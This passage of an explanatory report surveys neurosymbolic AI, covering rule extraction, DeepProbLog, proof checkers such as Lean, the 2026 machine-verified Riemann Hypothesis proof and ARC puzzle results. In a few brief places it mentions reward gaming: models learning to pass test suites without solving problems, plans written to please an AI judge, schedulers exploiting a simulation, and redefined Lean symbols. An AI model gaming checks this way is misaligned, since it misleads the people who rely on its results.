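Some of the rules could come from the network itself, so that people don't have to write them all. This is the idea behind knowledge extraction, the first step of the cycle that d'Avila Garcez proposes. One method gives the trained network many inputs, records its outputs, and fits a decision tree to the input-output pairs. Each path through the tree is an if-then rule that a person can read. Other methods produce a graph, a computer program or a smaller network.

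Fidelity measures how well the extracted rules match the network. In the simplest case, it is the share of inputs on which the two agree:

fidelity = inputs with the same answer from rules and network / all inputs tested

If the rules and the network agree on 950 of 1,000 inputs, fidelity is 95%. Fidelity is different from accuracy. If a network wrongly classifies every photograph of a husky as a wolf, perfectly faithful rules will do the same. A person may then be able to spot the mistake in the rules and correct it. d'Avila Garcez also suggests using extracted rules to ask "what if" questions, such as what smallest change to a patient's data would reverse a diagnosis.

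He also claims that a symbolic description eliminates the build-up of errors that troubles neural networks in long chains of reasoning. Applying a rule a thousand times adds no noise, but an extracted rule can be wrong to begin with, and its error then carries through to the end of the chain. If each of four rules in a chain is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all four will be right only about 81% of the time. Extraction replaces random errors with fixed ones, which are at least easier to find.

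d'Avila Garcez is more hopeful about extracting rules from networks that handle both text and images than from language models, because one kind of data can help explain the other. This is one of the few places in this literature where the multimodal and neurosymbolic parts of the convergence claim support each other directly, though he adds that it remains a major challenge.

### The cost of exact probabilities

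An image of a digit has ten possible readings, so two images allow 100 combinations, six images (enough for two three-digit numbers) allow a million, and ten allow ten billion. DeepProbLog avoids checking each combination separately by compiling the rules into a circuit, a network of additions and multiplications that does repeated steps only once. Evaluating the circuit takes time proportional to its size, but for some problems the circuit grows exponentially.

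The DeepProbLog team's longer paper, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), gives some timings. For adding two digits, preparing the circuit took about 0.01 seconds per example, and evaluating it along with the network took 0.002 seconds. For a simplified poker game with four kinds of card, the times were 1.3 and 0.05 seconds. The software can store and reuse circuits, which saves most of the preparation (the digit task needs only 19, one for each sum). Even so, according to the paper, exact calculation can be "prohibitively expensive" for large problems, such as filling the gaps in a big database of facts.

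Faster computers won't entirely remove this obstacle. The general problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an arbitrary logic puzzle. Nobody knows an efficient way to do that, and most experts think there isn't one.

The best reply is to approximate the calculation. Marra and colleagues describe methods that sample some of the combinations, methods that train a second network to predict the result, and methods that calculate an upper and a lower bound and narrow the gap until time runs out. In protein design, an approximation that uses the probability of each variable given its neighbours has allowed training on samples with several thousand interacting amino acids. Approximation can weaken the guarantees that made logic attractive, but bounds are still useful because a user can act on knowing that the probability of an accident is between 1%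 and 3%. A plain neural network would also approximate this probability, but would give no bounds.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

A network can satisfy every rule and still assign the wrong meanings to the symbols, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. Marra and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Its network may learn to classify pedestrians as red lights. This mistake won't show up in training, because the car should stop in both cases. If engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights, the ambulance may run people over.

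Digit addition can go wrong in the same way if the labels are weaker. Suppose the training data are sets of three images, and the only rule is that the first two digits add up to the third. The network can then satisfy the rule every time by reading every image as a 0, since 0 + 0 = 0, without learning to tell the digits apart.

The 2019 DeepProbLog paper measured how often something like this happens. Each image showed two coins and was labelled only by whether they were on the same side. The system had one network for each coin. These labels don't determine which side is heads or which network should look at which coin, so four solutions fit the data equally well. The researchers trained the system 100 times, then repeated the experiment with a few extra examples that also gave the side of one coin.

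| Extra labelled examples | Runs that found the intended solution | Runs that found another solution | Runs that found none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| 5 | 40% | 21% | 39% |
| 10 | 92% | 1% | 7% |
| 20 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

Without extra labels, a quarter of the runs that found a solution found the intended one, as expected by chance. Ten labelled examples almost solved the problem. This is the most encouraging reply to the shortcut objection, because labelling ten examples takes almost no effort. But a coin has only two sides, while the poker game has more than two kinds of card. There, 4 of 10 runs failed even though a tenth of the examples had an extra label for the shared card. Some networks swapped queens and aces, and others read queens as kings.

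A general system would need thousands of concepts, many of them harder to label than playing cards. Pretrained models that connect images and language could supply the labels, and Marra and colleagues describe a method in which such models name a network's concepts without human help. The two approaches complement each other, since the pretrained model provides the meanings and the logic provides the rules. But the network may inherit the pretrained model's errors, which can go unnoticed when the final answers are correct.

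### Who supplies the symbols

The digit program needed ten symbols and one rule. For human-level general intelligence, someone has to provide the symbols and rules for cooking, contract law, small talk and everything else an educated adult can deal with. The best-known attempt is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Its staff wrote down common sense by hand as logical statements, on the theory that a machine with enough of them could understand ordinary situations.

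Although Yang (2026) favours neurosymbolic AI, in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* Yang takes Cyc as evidence that people can't build a universal symbol system from scratch, though they can build one for a narrow field such as theorem proving. Yang proposes using data to align, merge and extend the many symbol systems that already exist in different fields. This work is still in progress and has no results yet.

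Cyc's staff also had no language models. A modern model can write thousands of plausible rules in an afternoon, so the work that held Cyc back would now take much less labour. The harder problem may be that some knowledge doesn't fit into rules. Yang contrasts a computer's hash function, whose output is either exactly right or wrong, with judging whether two words are near-synonyms, which is a matter of degree. Ludwig Wittgenstein made a similar point about the word "game", whose uses overlap without sharing any one feature. A designer therefore has to decide which knowledge belongs in rules and which in the network, and Yang lists this as an unsolved problem.

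### Chips that suit multiplication

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Graphics processors (GPUs) are well suited to this because they perform the same operation on many neighbouring numbers at once. A logic program reads from scattered places in memory, and its next step often depends on what it has just found. *REASON* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that matrix multiplication reached 96.8% of the processor's computing throughput, while logic reached 14.7%. The data for multiplication were already in the processor's fastest memory 88.5% of the time, compared with 37% for logic.

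Researchers timed six systems that combine neural networks with logic or probabilistic reasoning. In AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's program for geometry problems, the symbolic part performed 19.3% of the arithmetic operations but took 63.8% of the running time.

Their solution, REASON, is a design for a small processor that sits beside the GPU. Its units form a tree, so messages can travel from the top to every branch, and results back up, in a few steps. While REASON does the logic for one batch of problems, the GPU runs the neural network for the next. The design takes up 6 square millimetres and uses 2.12 watts. Wan and colleagues report that it is about 12 times as fast as a desktop GPU and 50 times as fast as a small GPU made for robots and other devices, with 310 to 681 times the energy efficiency. They also report that it finishes a task in 0.8 seconds.

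These figures need some caution. The GPU times come from real hardware, but those for REASON come from a chip layout and a simulator. Wan and colleagues also describe the 12-fold gain as applying to whole tasks, which is hard to reconcile with their own measurements. In all six systems, the neural part took at least 36% of the running time on the desktop GPU. Even if the logic took no time, the whole system would be less than three times as fast, so the 12-fold gain makes more sense for the reasoning part alone. Against the A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, the reported speed gain is only 1.6-fold, though the energy saving is still 268-fold.

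Even with these reservations, REASON suggests that hardware is the least fundamental of the four obstacles. Companies could build chips for logic, but they currently have little reason to, because the most profitable AI systems mostly multiply matrices. Researchers also have little reason to develop large logical systems that run slowly on the chips they can buy.

### How large these systems are

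Nobody seems to have published a ranking of tightly integrated systems by size, and any ranking would depend on how tight the integration has to be. DeepProbLog's digit network has about 44,000 parameters, and a language model with 100 billion is more than two million times as large. This comparison is a little unfair, since reading digits doesn't require a big network and Manhaeve and colleagues were demonstrating a method. But the experiments with Logic Tensor Networks were also small, with 200 examples in the crab data and only 50 training points in the simplest task. Yang wrote in 2026 that most neurosymbolic models still have a small neural part and handle a single kind of task.

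GeLaTo is probably the largest candidate among the systems that Wan and colleagues tested. It makes a language model's text satisfy given constraints, such as including certain words. At each step, a smaller probabilistic model estimates how likely each possible next word is to lead to a text that meets the constraints, and the software adjusts the language model's probabilities accordingly. The smaller of the language models that Wan and colleagues ran it with had 7 billion parameters, which is within a factor of a hundred or so of the largest language models. But GeLaTo only steers a language model after training, so the logic has no effect on what the model learned. No one seems to have published an example of a frontier-sized language model with explicit logic in its architecture or its main training loss.

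## Pairing language models with proof checkers

Mathematicians and AI companies have had more success with large language models by keeping the logic outside the network, in a separate proof checker. The model proposes a proof, and the checker checks whether it is valid. Mathematics is a good test of this arrangement because systems with and without a checker have attempted the same problems.

### What Lean checks

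In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber*, twelve referees worked on the proof for four years and would only say that they were 99% sure it was right. Hales decided to have a computer check it, and the project lasted from January 2003 to August 2014.

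Lean is a programming language in which people, and now AI models, write proofs that a computer can check. Leonardo de Moura created it at Microsoft in 2013, originally to prove that software had no bugs. A complete theorem can take two lines:

```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a :=
  Nat.add_comm a b
```

The first line names the theorem, declares that a and b are natural numbers, and states what must be proved. The second line is the proof, which cites a library fact that the order of addition doesn't matter. Lean treats the statement as a type and the proof as an object that must have that type. If the second line cited `Nat.mul_comm a b`, the matching fact about multiplication, Lean would reject the theorem, because that object proves a × b = b × a. The library fact has its own proof, which rests on simpler ones, down to definitions and a few axioms.

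Most of Lean's code translates shorthand like this into fully explicit logic. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks the logic step by step, so a bug elsewhere can't make a false theorem pass. The kernel has had bugs too. But Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and that two versions are unlikely to share a bug.

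Lean can't check that a statement means what its author thinks it means. For example, its subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5. Someone who forgets this can prove a valid theorem that isn't the one they intended.

### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from January 2024, joins a language model to a deduction engine, a program that applies the rules of geometry. (Chiatti and colleagues write that its proofs are in Lean, but it uses its own small language for diagrams.) DeepMind illustrates the method with a triangle ABC in which AB and AC are equal and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal:

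1. The engine derives everything it can from the given facts. It runs out of new facts before it reaches the goal.
2. The language model proposes an addition to the diagram, the midpoint D of the side BC.
3. The engine runs again. The triangles ABD and ACD now have three matching sides, so their angles match too, and the proof is complete.

Harder problems require adding several points. There are infinitely many to choose from and no known rule for picking a useful one, so a network is well suited to the task. The network learned from 100 million proofs that the engine had produced from random diagrams, with no human examples.

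AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, a yearly contest for school students. According to the team's paper in *Nature*, the symbolic engine alone solved 14, the engine with hand-written advice on adding points solved 18, and GPT-4 alone solved none. These comparisons come close to testing each component without the other, and they support the view that language models of that time and symbolic engines complemented each other.

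AlphaProof handles other kinds of mathematics and does use Lean. DeepMind first had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Many translations were unfaithful, but the system could still practise on them. A network then proposes one proof step at a time. Lean applies the step and returns either an error or a list of what remains to be proved. A search program explores the promising branches. When the search completes a proof, the network trains on it and moves on to harder problems. Belle and Marcus see the same structure here as in AlphaGeometry, in which a language model supplies suggestions to a search and a symbolic program verifies the results.

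At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and an improved AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, which is silver-medal level and one point short of gold. The two problems they missed were in combinatorics. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof needed up to three days for some of them, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. It used part of the extra time to generate variations on the hardest problems and train on them. The full paper came out in November 2025, according to the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean.

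### The same contest without a checker

A year later, at the 2025 Olympiad, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind no longer needed the translation or the extra days. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' time limit. Each solved five of the six problems and scored 35, enough for gold. The Olympiad's coordinators marked DeepMind's proofs, while OpenAI hired three former medallists to mark its proofs.

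Other companies, including the American start-up Harmonic, kept to the formal route. Harmonic reported that its system Aristotle also solved five problems, with proofs that Lean had checked. The two routes therefore reached the same level in the same summer. Companies reported perfect scores for the 2026 Olympiad, but self-reported scores deserve less trust than marks from the coordinators.

This is evidence against the necessity premise. In 2024 the best system needed a symbolic program to search for proofs, but a year later a language model could do better on its own. However, a good solution to a contest problem fits on a page or two, so errors have little room to build up, and trained people can mark it in an afternoon.

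### Learning from a checker

A system that works without a checker may still have gained its ability by training with one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts many problems during training and a checker marks each attempt. In mathematics, the checker may be Lean or a program that compares the final answer with the correct one. In coding, it is usually a test suite.

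The Chinese company DeepSeek used a simple version for its R1 models. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each right answer gets a reward r of 1 and each wrong one 0. The software then calculates how much better or worse each answer is than the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

If two answers out of eight are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all eight are wrong, there is nothing to learn from, so the method works only on problems that the model can already solve occasionally.

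DeepSeek reported that this training raised one model's score on a 2024 American school contest from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model had no checker to consult during the test, so whatever it had gained from the symbolic program was in its parameters.

It is unclear how much of the gain from training a language model with a proof checker comes from the checker itself. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small language model specialized for mathematics, with correct rewards and raised its score on a standard test by 29.1 percentage points. They then repeated the training with random rewards, which comes close to removing the checker, and the score still rose by 21.4 points. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so that training must mostly have brought out habits the model already had. Other families of model gained little or nothing from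 random rewards, which suggests that the checker matters more for them.

Rewarding only the final answer can also reward faulty arguments that end in the right number. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov and colleagues had experts mark full proofs by leading reasoning models on six problems from that year's US Olympiad. All but one of the models got less than 5% of the marks. The gold medals came only about four months later, so this weakness didn't last either. Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind has published its training method in full, so it is possible that a proof checker helped.

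### The machine proofs of 2026

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard maths problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The best score was about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025. In September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. A program can grade each problem by comparing the model's final answer with the correct one, so a high score doesn't show that the model's reasoning would pass peer review.

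On 6 October OpenAI published research mathematics by an unreleased model. The Next Web counted 722 manuscripts, and Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, counted 719. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports 706 significant results. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026), an outsider, downloaded all the Lean proofs and found them internally consistent, but did not understand any of them.

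VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports an even bigger result, a machine-verified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November after working with Claude for about six weeks. He published about 17 million lines of Lean but no conventional paper. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports his explanation that the machine-written draft was unreadable and more than 250,000 pages long.

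The primary record is *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement that the Lean and Mathlib communities issued the next day. It certifies that the proof is correct, based on four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before the release.

One test is whether the statement is right. Alpöge used the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that version more than a year earlier. In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. Another test is whether the code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file.

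Another test is whether the code proves that exact statement. An author could redefine a symbol early in the code so that the familiar wording means something easy to prove. Lean users took such tricks seriously well before this proof. In the Lean Zulip chat (2025), one user recalled that the community had immediately found ways to cheat a proposed blockchain scheme for verified Lean proofs. For Alpöge's proof, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent programs confirmed that this statement matched the theorem he had proved.

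The remaining test is whether the proof exploits a flaw in Lean. The most detailed results are in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) by Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT. He found that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. An independent kernel written in Rust accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes. Another, con-leche, took just over three minutes, and it comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem as long as set theory is sound. Older versions of con-leche and a related checker neither accepted nor rejected the proof because they didn't support one construction in the code, which a newer version of con-leche supports.

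Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose proof he was checking. He published the files so that anyone with a large enough computer could repeat the work rather than rely on his word. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

So independent checkers have confirmed the central claim, that this code proves Mathlib's statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities certify only the classical hypothesis, although Sutherland's checks also cover a generalised version for related functions. Peer review has barely started. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, hadn't decided in December whether to pay, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. No human fully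 understands the argument yet, as the Oxford mathematician James Maynard points out in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A shorter version by Luke Sernau and collaborators may help. VentureBeat reports that it has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and has also passed checks by several kernels.

For other results that year, it was less clear that the formal statement matched the mathematical claim. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a Lean proof that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, are different. According to Anthropic's paper, whether its Lean statements matched the mathematical claims "was judged only by AI readers". OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, passes the checkers, but according to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro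 nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, mathematicians dispute whether it answers the original prize question.

### AlphaEvolve

The pairing also works for problems that don't involve proof, as long as a program can score the answer. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, a person supplies a working program and a second program that scores it. Language models suggest changes to the first program, AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version, and the models build on the best versions in the next round.

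One task was to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of numbers with as few multiplications as possible. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 grids with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Using his method at two levels gives 7 × 7 = 49 for the larger grids. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers. AlphaEvolve also improved the rules Google uses to assign jobs to its computers, which the company says recovers 0.7% of its worldwide computing capacity.

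These two successes were checked in different ways. Algebra can confirm that the 48 multiplications always give the right product. A simulation of a data centre only estimates how well a scheduling rule will do, and a rule could score well by exploiting something unrealistic in the simulation. DeepMind's researchers say the method's main limitation is that it needs an automatic scorer.

### Finding, training and certifying

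The symbolic program can therefore have up to three jobs. It can help find the answer, train the model, or certify the result.

| System | Finding | Training | Certifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | Yes, by generating examples | Yes |
| AlphaProof | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI and DeepMind, 2025 Olympiad | No | Not disclosed | No, people marked the proofs |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | Yes | No |
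| Alpöge and Claude, Riemann Hypothesis | Unclear | Probably | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve | Yes | No | Only when the score is exact |

The evidence is strongest for certifying proofs. Volunteers checked 17 million lines in a day, which no group of people could have done by reading. On the day of Alpöge's release, mathematicians learned of a rival 900-page proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. He had shown it to colleagues months before, and Understanding AI later reported that mathematicians were still working through it.

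Language models have also removed most of the labour that used to make certifying proofs impractical. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) mentions the "de Bruijn factor", the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. Axiom Math, a start-up, had AI agents translate a standard reference on algebraic geometry into Lean, and 7,654 pages became about 16 million lines, or roughly 2,100 lines per page. At 45 lines to a printed page, the de Bruijn factor is nearly 50. De Moura told Superinteressante that Buzzard had planned five years for a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that AI then finished it in 11 days. The network and the kernel complement each other, since the network can write proofs this long and the kernel can check that they are correct.

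The evidence for using checkers in training is good but uneven. Models clearly get better at mathematics and code when a checker grades their practice answers, but in one well-known case random rewards produced about three-quarters of the gain. Using checkers this way also supports an unusual version of the convergence claim, in which people need symbolic programs to build a capable system but the finished system can run without them.

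The case that language models need symbolic tools to find proofs has weakened. AlphaGeometry depended on its symbolic engine in 2024, but by 2025 Olympiad problems no longer required one. The evidence from research mathematics is mixed. In August 2026 Anthropic described a new result about the zeta function that Claude found while trying and failing to prove the Riemann Hypothesis. Claude wrote it up as an ordinary paper, and a Lean version followed while two mathematicians examined the argument. Lean seems to have been used there to check the result rather than to come up with the idea.

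In Alpöge's account of the November proof, he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 method for a simpler version of the problem and found a substitute for a step that doesn't work for whole numbers. Claude then worked out how long the resulting chain of transformations had to be. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician interviewed in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement related to the hypothesis, but thought at first glance that Alpöge's proof was completely different.

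Still, Lean probably helped produce the proof as well as check the finished text. The exported proof contains about 1.4 million definitions and results beyond those needed to state the theorems. If a model got each one right 99.9999% of the time and its errors were independent, it would finish without a mistake only about a quarter of the time. A checker that reports each failure lets the model repair a step before building on it. Voting also corrected errors at each step in the million-move Tower of Hanoi, but a checker can catch even a mistake that the model would make every time.

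### Where no program can mark the answer

Proofs are unusually easy to check because their rules are complete and explicit. Software is harder to check because a test suite covers only the cases that somebody thought of, and a model trained against one can learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. Lean can prove that a program meets its specification, but a person still has to get the specification right.

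In physics, a proof checker can verify only part of a result. On 15 November OpenAI published work in which GPT-6 Astra did the detailed proofs for a way to define the Standard Model, the theory of known particles, on a grid of points. Lean could check parts of the mathematics, but it is still unknown whether the grid version behaves properly as the points move closer together. Nathaniel Craig, the physicist who led the work, calls it "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice". Ten days later Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, posted an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity, developed with Astra over about 400 million tokens. VentureBeat describes it as unverified and contested. Even if Lean verified all the mathematics in the proposal, that wouldn't show that gravity works that way.

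Skills that a model learns from a checker might still carry over to tasks that have no checker. Mistral's training on text-only problems, for example, improved scores on questions with pictures, but those questions also have definite answers. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) compared more than 20 reasoning models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had improved little at other tasks. In a controlled experiment that trained models only on mathematical problems, the gains from reinforcement learning carried over to other subjects fairly well, while training models to imitate worked solutions often made them worse at those subjects. Skills can therefore transfer, depending on the training method, but the experiment provides little evidence about tasks that take days.

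Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. A program can check parts of a wedding plan by adding up the costs, comparing the guest list with the size of the room and making sure that the band isn't due before the hall opens. It can't check whether two divorced parents will tolerate sitting at the same table. For such judgements, developers can use a second language model to score answers against a list of criteria, which produces a reward for almost any task. But the second model is also a neural network that makes errors, and the model in training may learn to write plans that score well without suiting the couple.

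## Neural, symbolic and combined systems on the ARC puzzles

A program can check whether a proposed rule fits the examples in an ARC puzzle, but it can't confirm that this is the rule the puzzle's designer had in mind. Researchers have tried purely symbolic programs, neural networks and combinations of the two on these puzzles, so the results allow an unusually direct comparison of the three approaches.

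### How the puzzles work

François Chollet published the first set, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle has a few pairs of small coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. In this invented example, each number stands for a colour and 0 for an empty cell:

```
Pair 1              Pair 2              New grid

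2 0 0     0 0 0     0 5 0     0 0 0     6 0 0
0 0 3  →  0 0 0     0 4 0  →  0 5 0     0 0 7  →  ?
0 0 0     2 0 3     0 0 0     0 4 0     6 0 0
```

The coloured cells fall until they hit the floor or another cell. Pair 1 rules out "move everything down one row", because the 2 falls two rows. Pair 2 rules out "everything ends up in the bottom row", because the 5 lands on top of the 4. In the answer, the 6s fill the bottom two cells of the left column and the 7 is in the bottom right corner.

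Real grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. The rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as counting and movement, and most people can solve most of the puzzles. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) reports that the median attempt takes 2.3 minutes. But no two puzzles share a rule, so programmers can't write the rules in advance, and a handful of example pairs is far too little data for ordinary training.

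Chollet expected that a solver would need program synthesis, in which a computer writes a new short program for each puzzle. The obvious method is to try combinations of basic operations until one fits, but with 100 operations there are already 10 billion possible five-step programs. If a neural network could pick the five most promising operations at each step, only 3,125 programs would remain. Chollet therefore wanted the network to provide intuitive guesses about where to search and the program to provide exactness, which is the complementarity premise on a small scale.

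ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, leaves out puzzles that brute-force search could solve, and most of its puzzles combine two or more rules. The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes three test sets of 120 puzzles each. Anyone can see the public set. The semi-private set, used for live leaderboards, may have reached a few outside companies when they ran their models on it. No outsider has seen the private set, which decides the contests. Scores on the public set are the least reliable because designers can tune a system to it.

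### Program search and test-time training

The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching over hand-written operations such as "mirror the grid" and "crop to the largest object". A program found this way is exact, but the search can't find a rule that needs an operation nobody wrote.

Language models relax that limit because they can write ordinary code. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes a solver in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote candidate programs, an interpreter ran them on the example pairs, and the model revised the best ones over several rounds. The solver scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1. The best language models at the time scored 18% on their own, so letting the model test its programs made a large difference.

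In test-time training, the software continues training a network on the puzzle it is about to solve. If the puzzle has three pairs, hiding each pair in turn gives three practice puzzles with known answers. Rotating and mirroring these makes 24, and recolouring each in ten random ways makes 240. Turning the falling-cells puzzle on its side makes the cells slide sideways, which is a different rule but still a consistent one. After a short period of training on these puzzles, the network predicts the answer grid directly, without a program.

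A team called the ARChitects won the 2024 contest this way, scoring 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize (2024), the foundation that runs the contests. The 2025 winner, NVARC, built on their network. Its code repository also lists a large supply of synthetic puzzles and a tiny network that refines its answer by running repeatedly. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives NVARC's score as 24.03% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize puts the cost at $0.20 a puzzle. The top three entries all used test-time training. Program synthesis, the approach Chollet favours, didn't produce the top scores, but work combining it with language models came second in the separate awards for papers, according to ARC Prize (2025).

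### A solver without a neural network

Case and Danger's own solver, AlexNot, has no neural network. They published it on a personal website in 2026, without peer review. It looks for the program that best compresses the examples, penalising each program for both its errors and its length. In the falling-cells puzzle, a list of where every cell goes would reproduce both pairs perfectly, but it would be much longer than "let each cell fall" and useless on the new grid. AlexNot keeps a population of programs, makes small changes to them and retains the better ones. Hand-written pattern detectors suggest which changes to try, whereas Chollet's scheme uses a neural network for this.

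AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 puzzles in the public set (13.33%) at $0.000035 per puzzle, or less than half a cent for all 120. Case and Danger describe the score as on par with the top three of 2025, when third place scored 12.64%, but those scores came from the private set. Small neural networks do about as well, so AlexNot stands out for its very low cost rather than its accuracy. A network with 75 million parameters reached about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026). Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, reports 7% on ARC-AGI-2 from a small network trained from scratch in an hour and a half.

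AlexNot is fast enough that Case and Danger could also run NVARC within the contest's limits. Together the two scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, 7.5 points above NVARC's 24.03%. Case and Danger conclude that "neural + symbolic is better than either alone".

That is probably true here, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The live leaderboard uses the semi-private set, while NVARC's 24.03% comes from the private one. A gain of 7.5 points is about nine puzzles, and the selection of 120 puzzles for a set could easily move a score by four points either way, so the true gain could be considerably smaller. Some gain is plausible if the systems fail on different puzzles. If their successes were unrelated, at least one of them would solve about 34% of the puzzles, which isn't far above the pair's actual score. Running NVARC with and without AlexNot on the same set would show how much the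 combination helps.

A hybrid solver from November 2025 allows a cleaner comparison. It gave a language model a list of the objects in each grid and suggested transformations from a fixed library, discarding suggestions that didn't fit all the example pairs. The model's score on the public set rose from 16% to 24.4%. The symbolic part clearly helped, though the language model was weak by later standards.

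### Large models overtake the hybrids

In February 2026 Johan Land reached 72.9% on the semi-private set with a solver built from large language models. The models worked on each puzzle separately in text, in images and in code, and a judge model then compared all the reasoning and chose an answer. The best single model at the time, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2%, so the combination gained almost 19 points. Land's solver is arguably the ARC entry closest to the full combination described in the convergence claim, since it generates answers, uses more than one kind of data and writes programs.

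Single models soon overtook Land's solver. In July OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol scored a verified 92.5%. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, calls its cost per task negligible. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% the same month, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September OpenAI reported its own figure of 95.0% for its newer model, GPT-6 Astra.

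| System on ARC-AGI-2 | Method | Test set | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Symbolic program search | Public | 13.33% | $0.000035 |
| NVARC | Network with test-time training | Private | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| AlexNot and NVARC | Both, answers pooled | Semi-private | 31.53% | About $0.20, if NVARC's cost is unchanged |
| Land's solver | Several language models, with text, images and code | Semi-private | 72.9% | $38.99 |
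| GPT-5.6 Sol | One reasoning model | Semi-private | 92.5% | Low |

After NVARC's win, NVIDIA, whose researchers were on the team, wrote that ARC puzzles "can’t be solved through scale, memorization, or pattern scraping". Less than a year later, large models had solved nearly all of them. Scale may not be the only reason, because ARC puzzles are also well suited to training against a checker. A program can generate endless variations and compare each answer with the correct grid. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough to show how much it trained Sol this way.

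### ARC-AGI-3 and the two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with 135 small games that come without instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring, which compares the number of actions with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

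If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI gets 1% for the level even though it finished. Later levels count for more. Sol's score of 7.8% in July therefore doesn't mean that it finished 7.8% of the games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the 25 public games.

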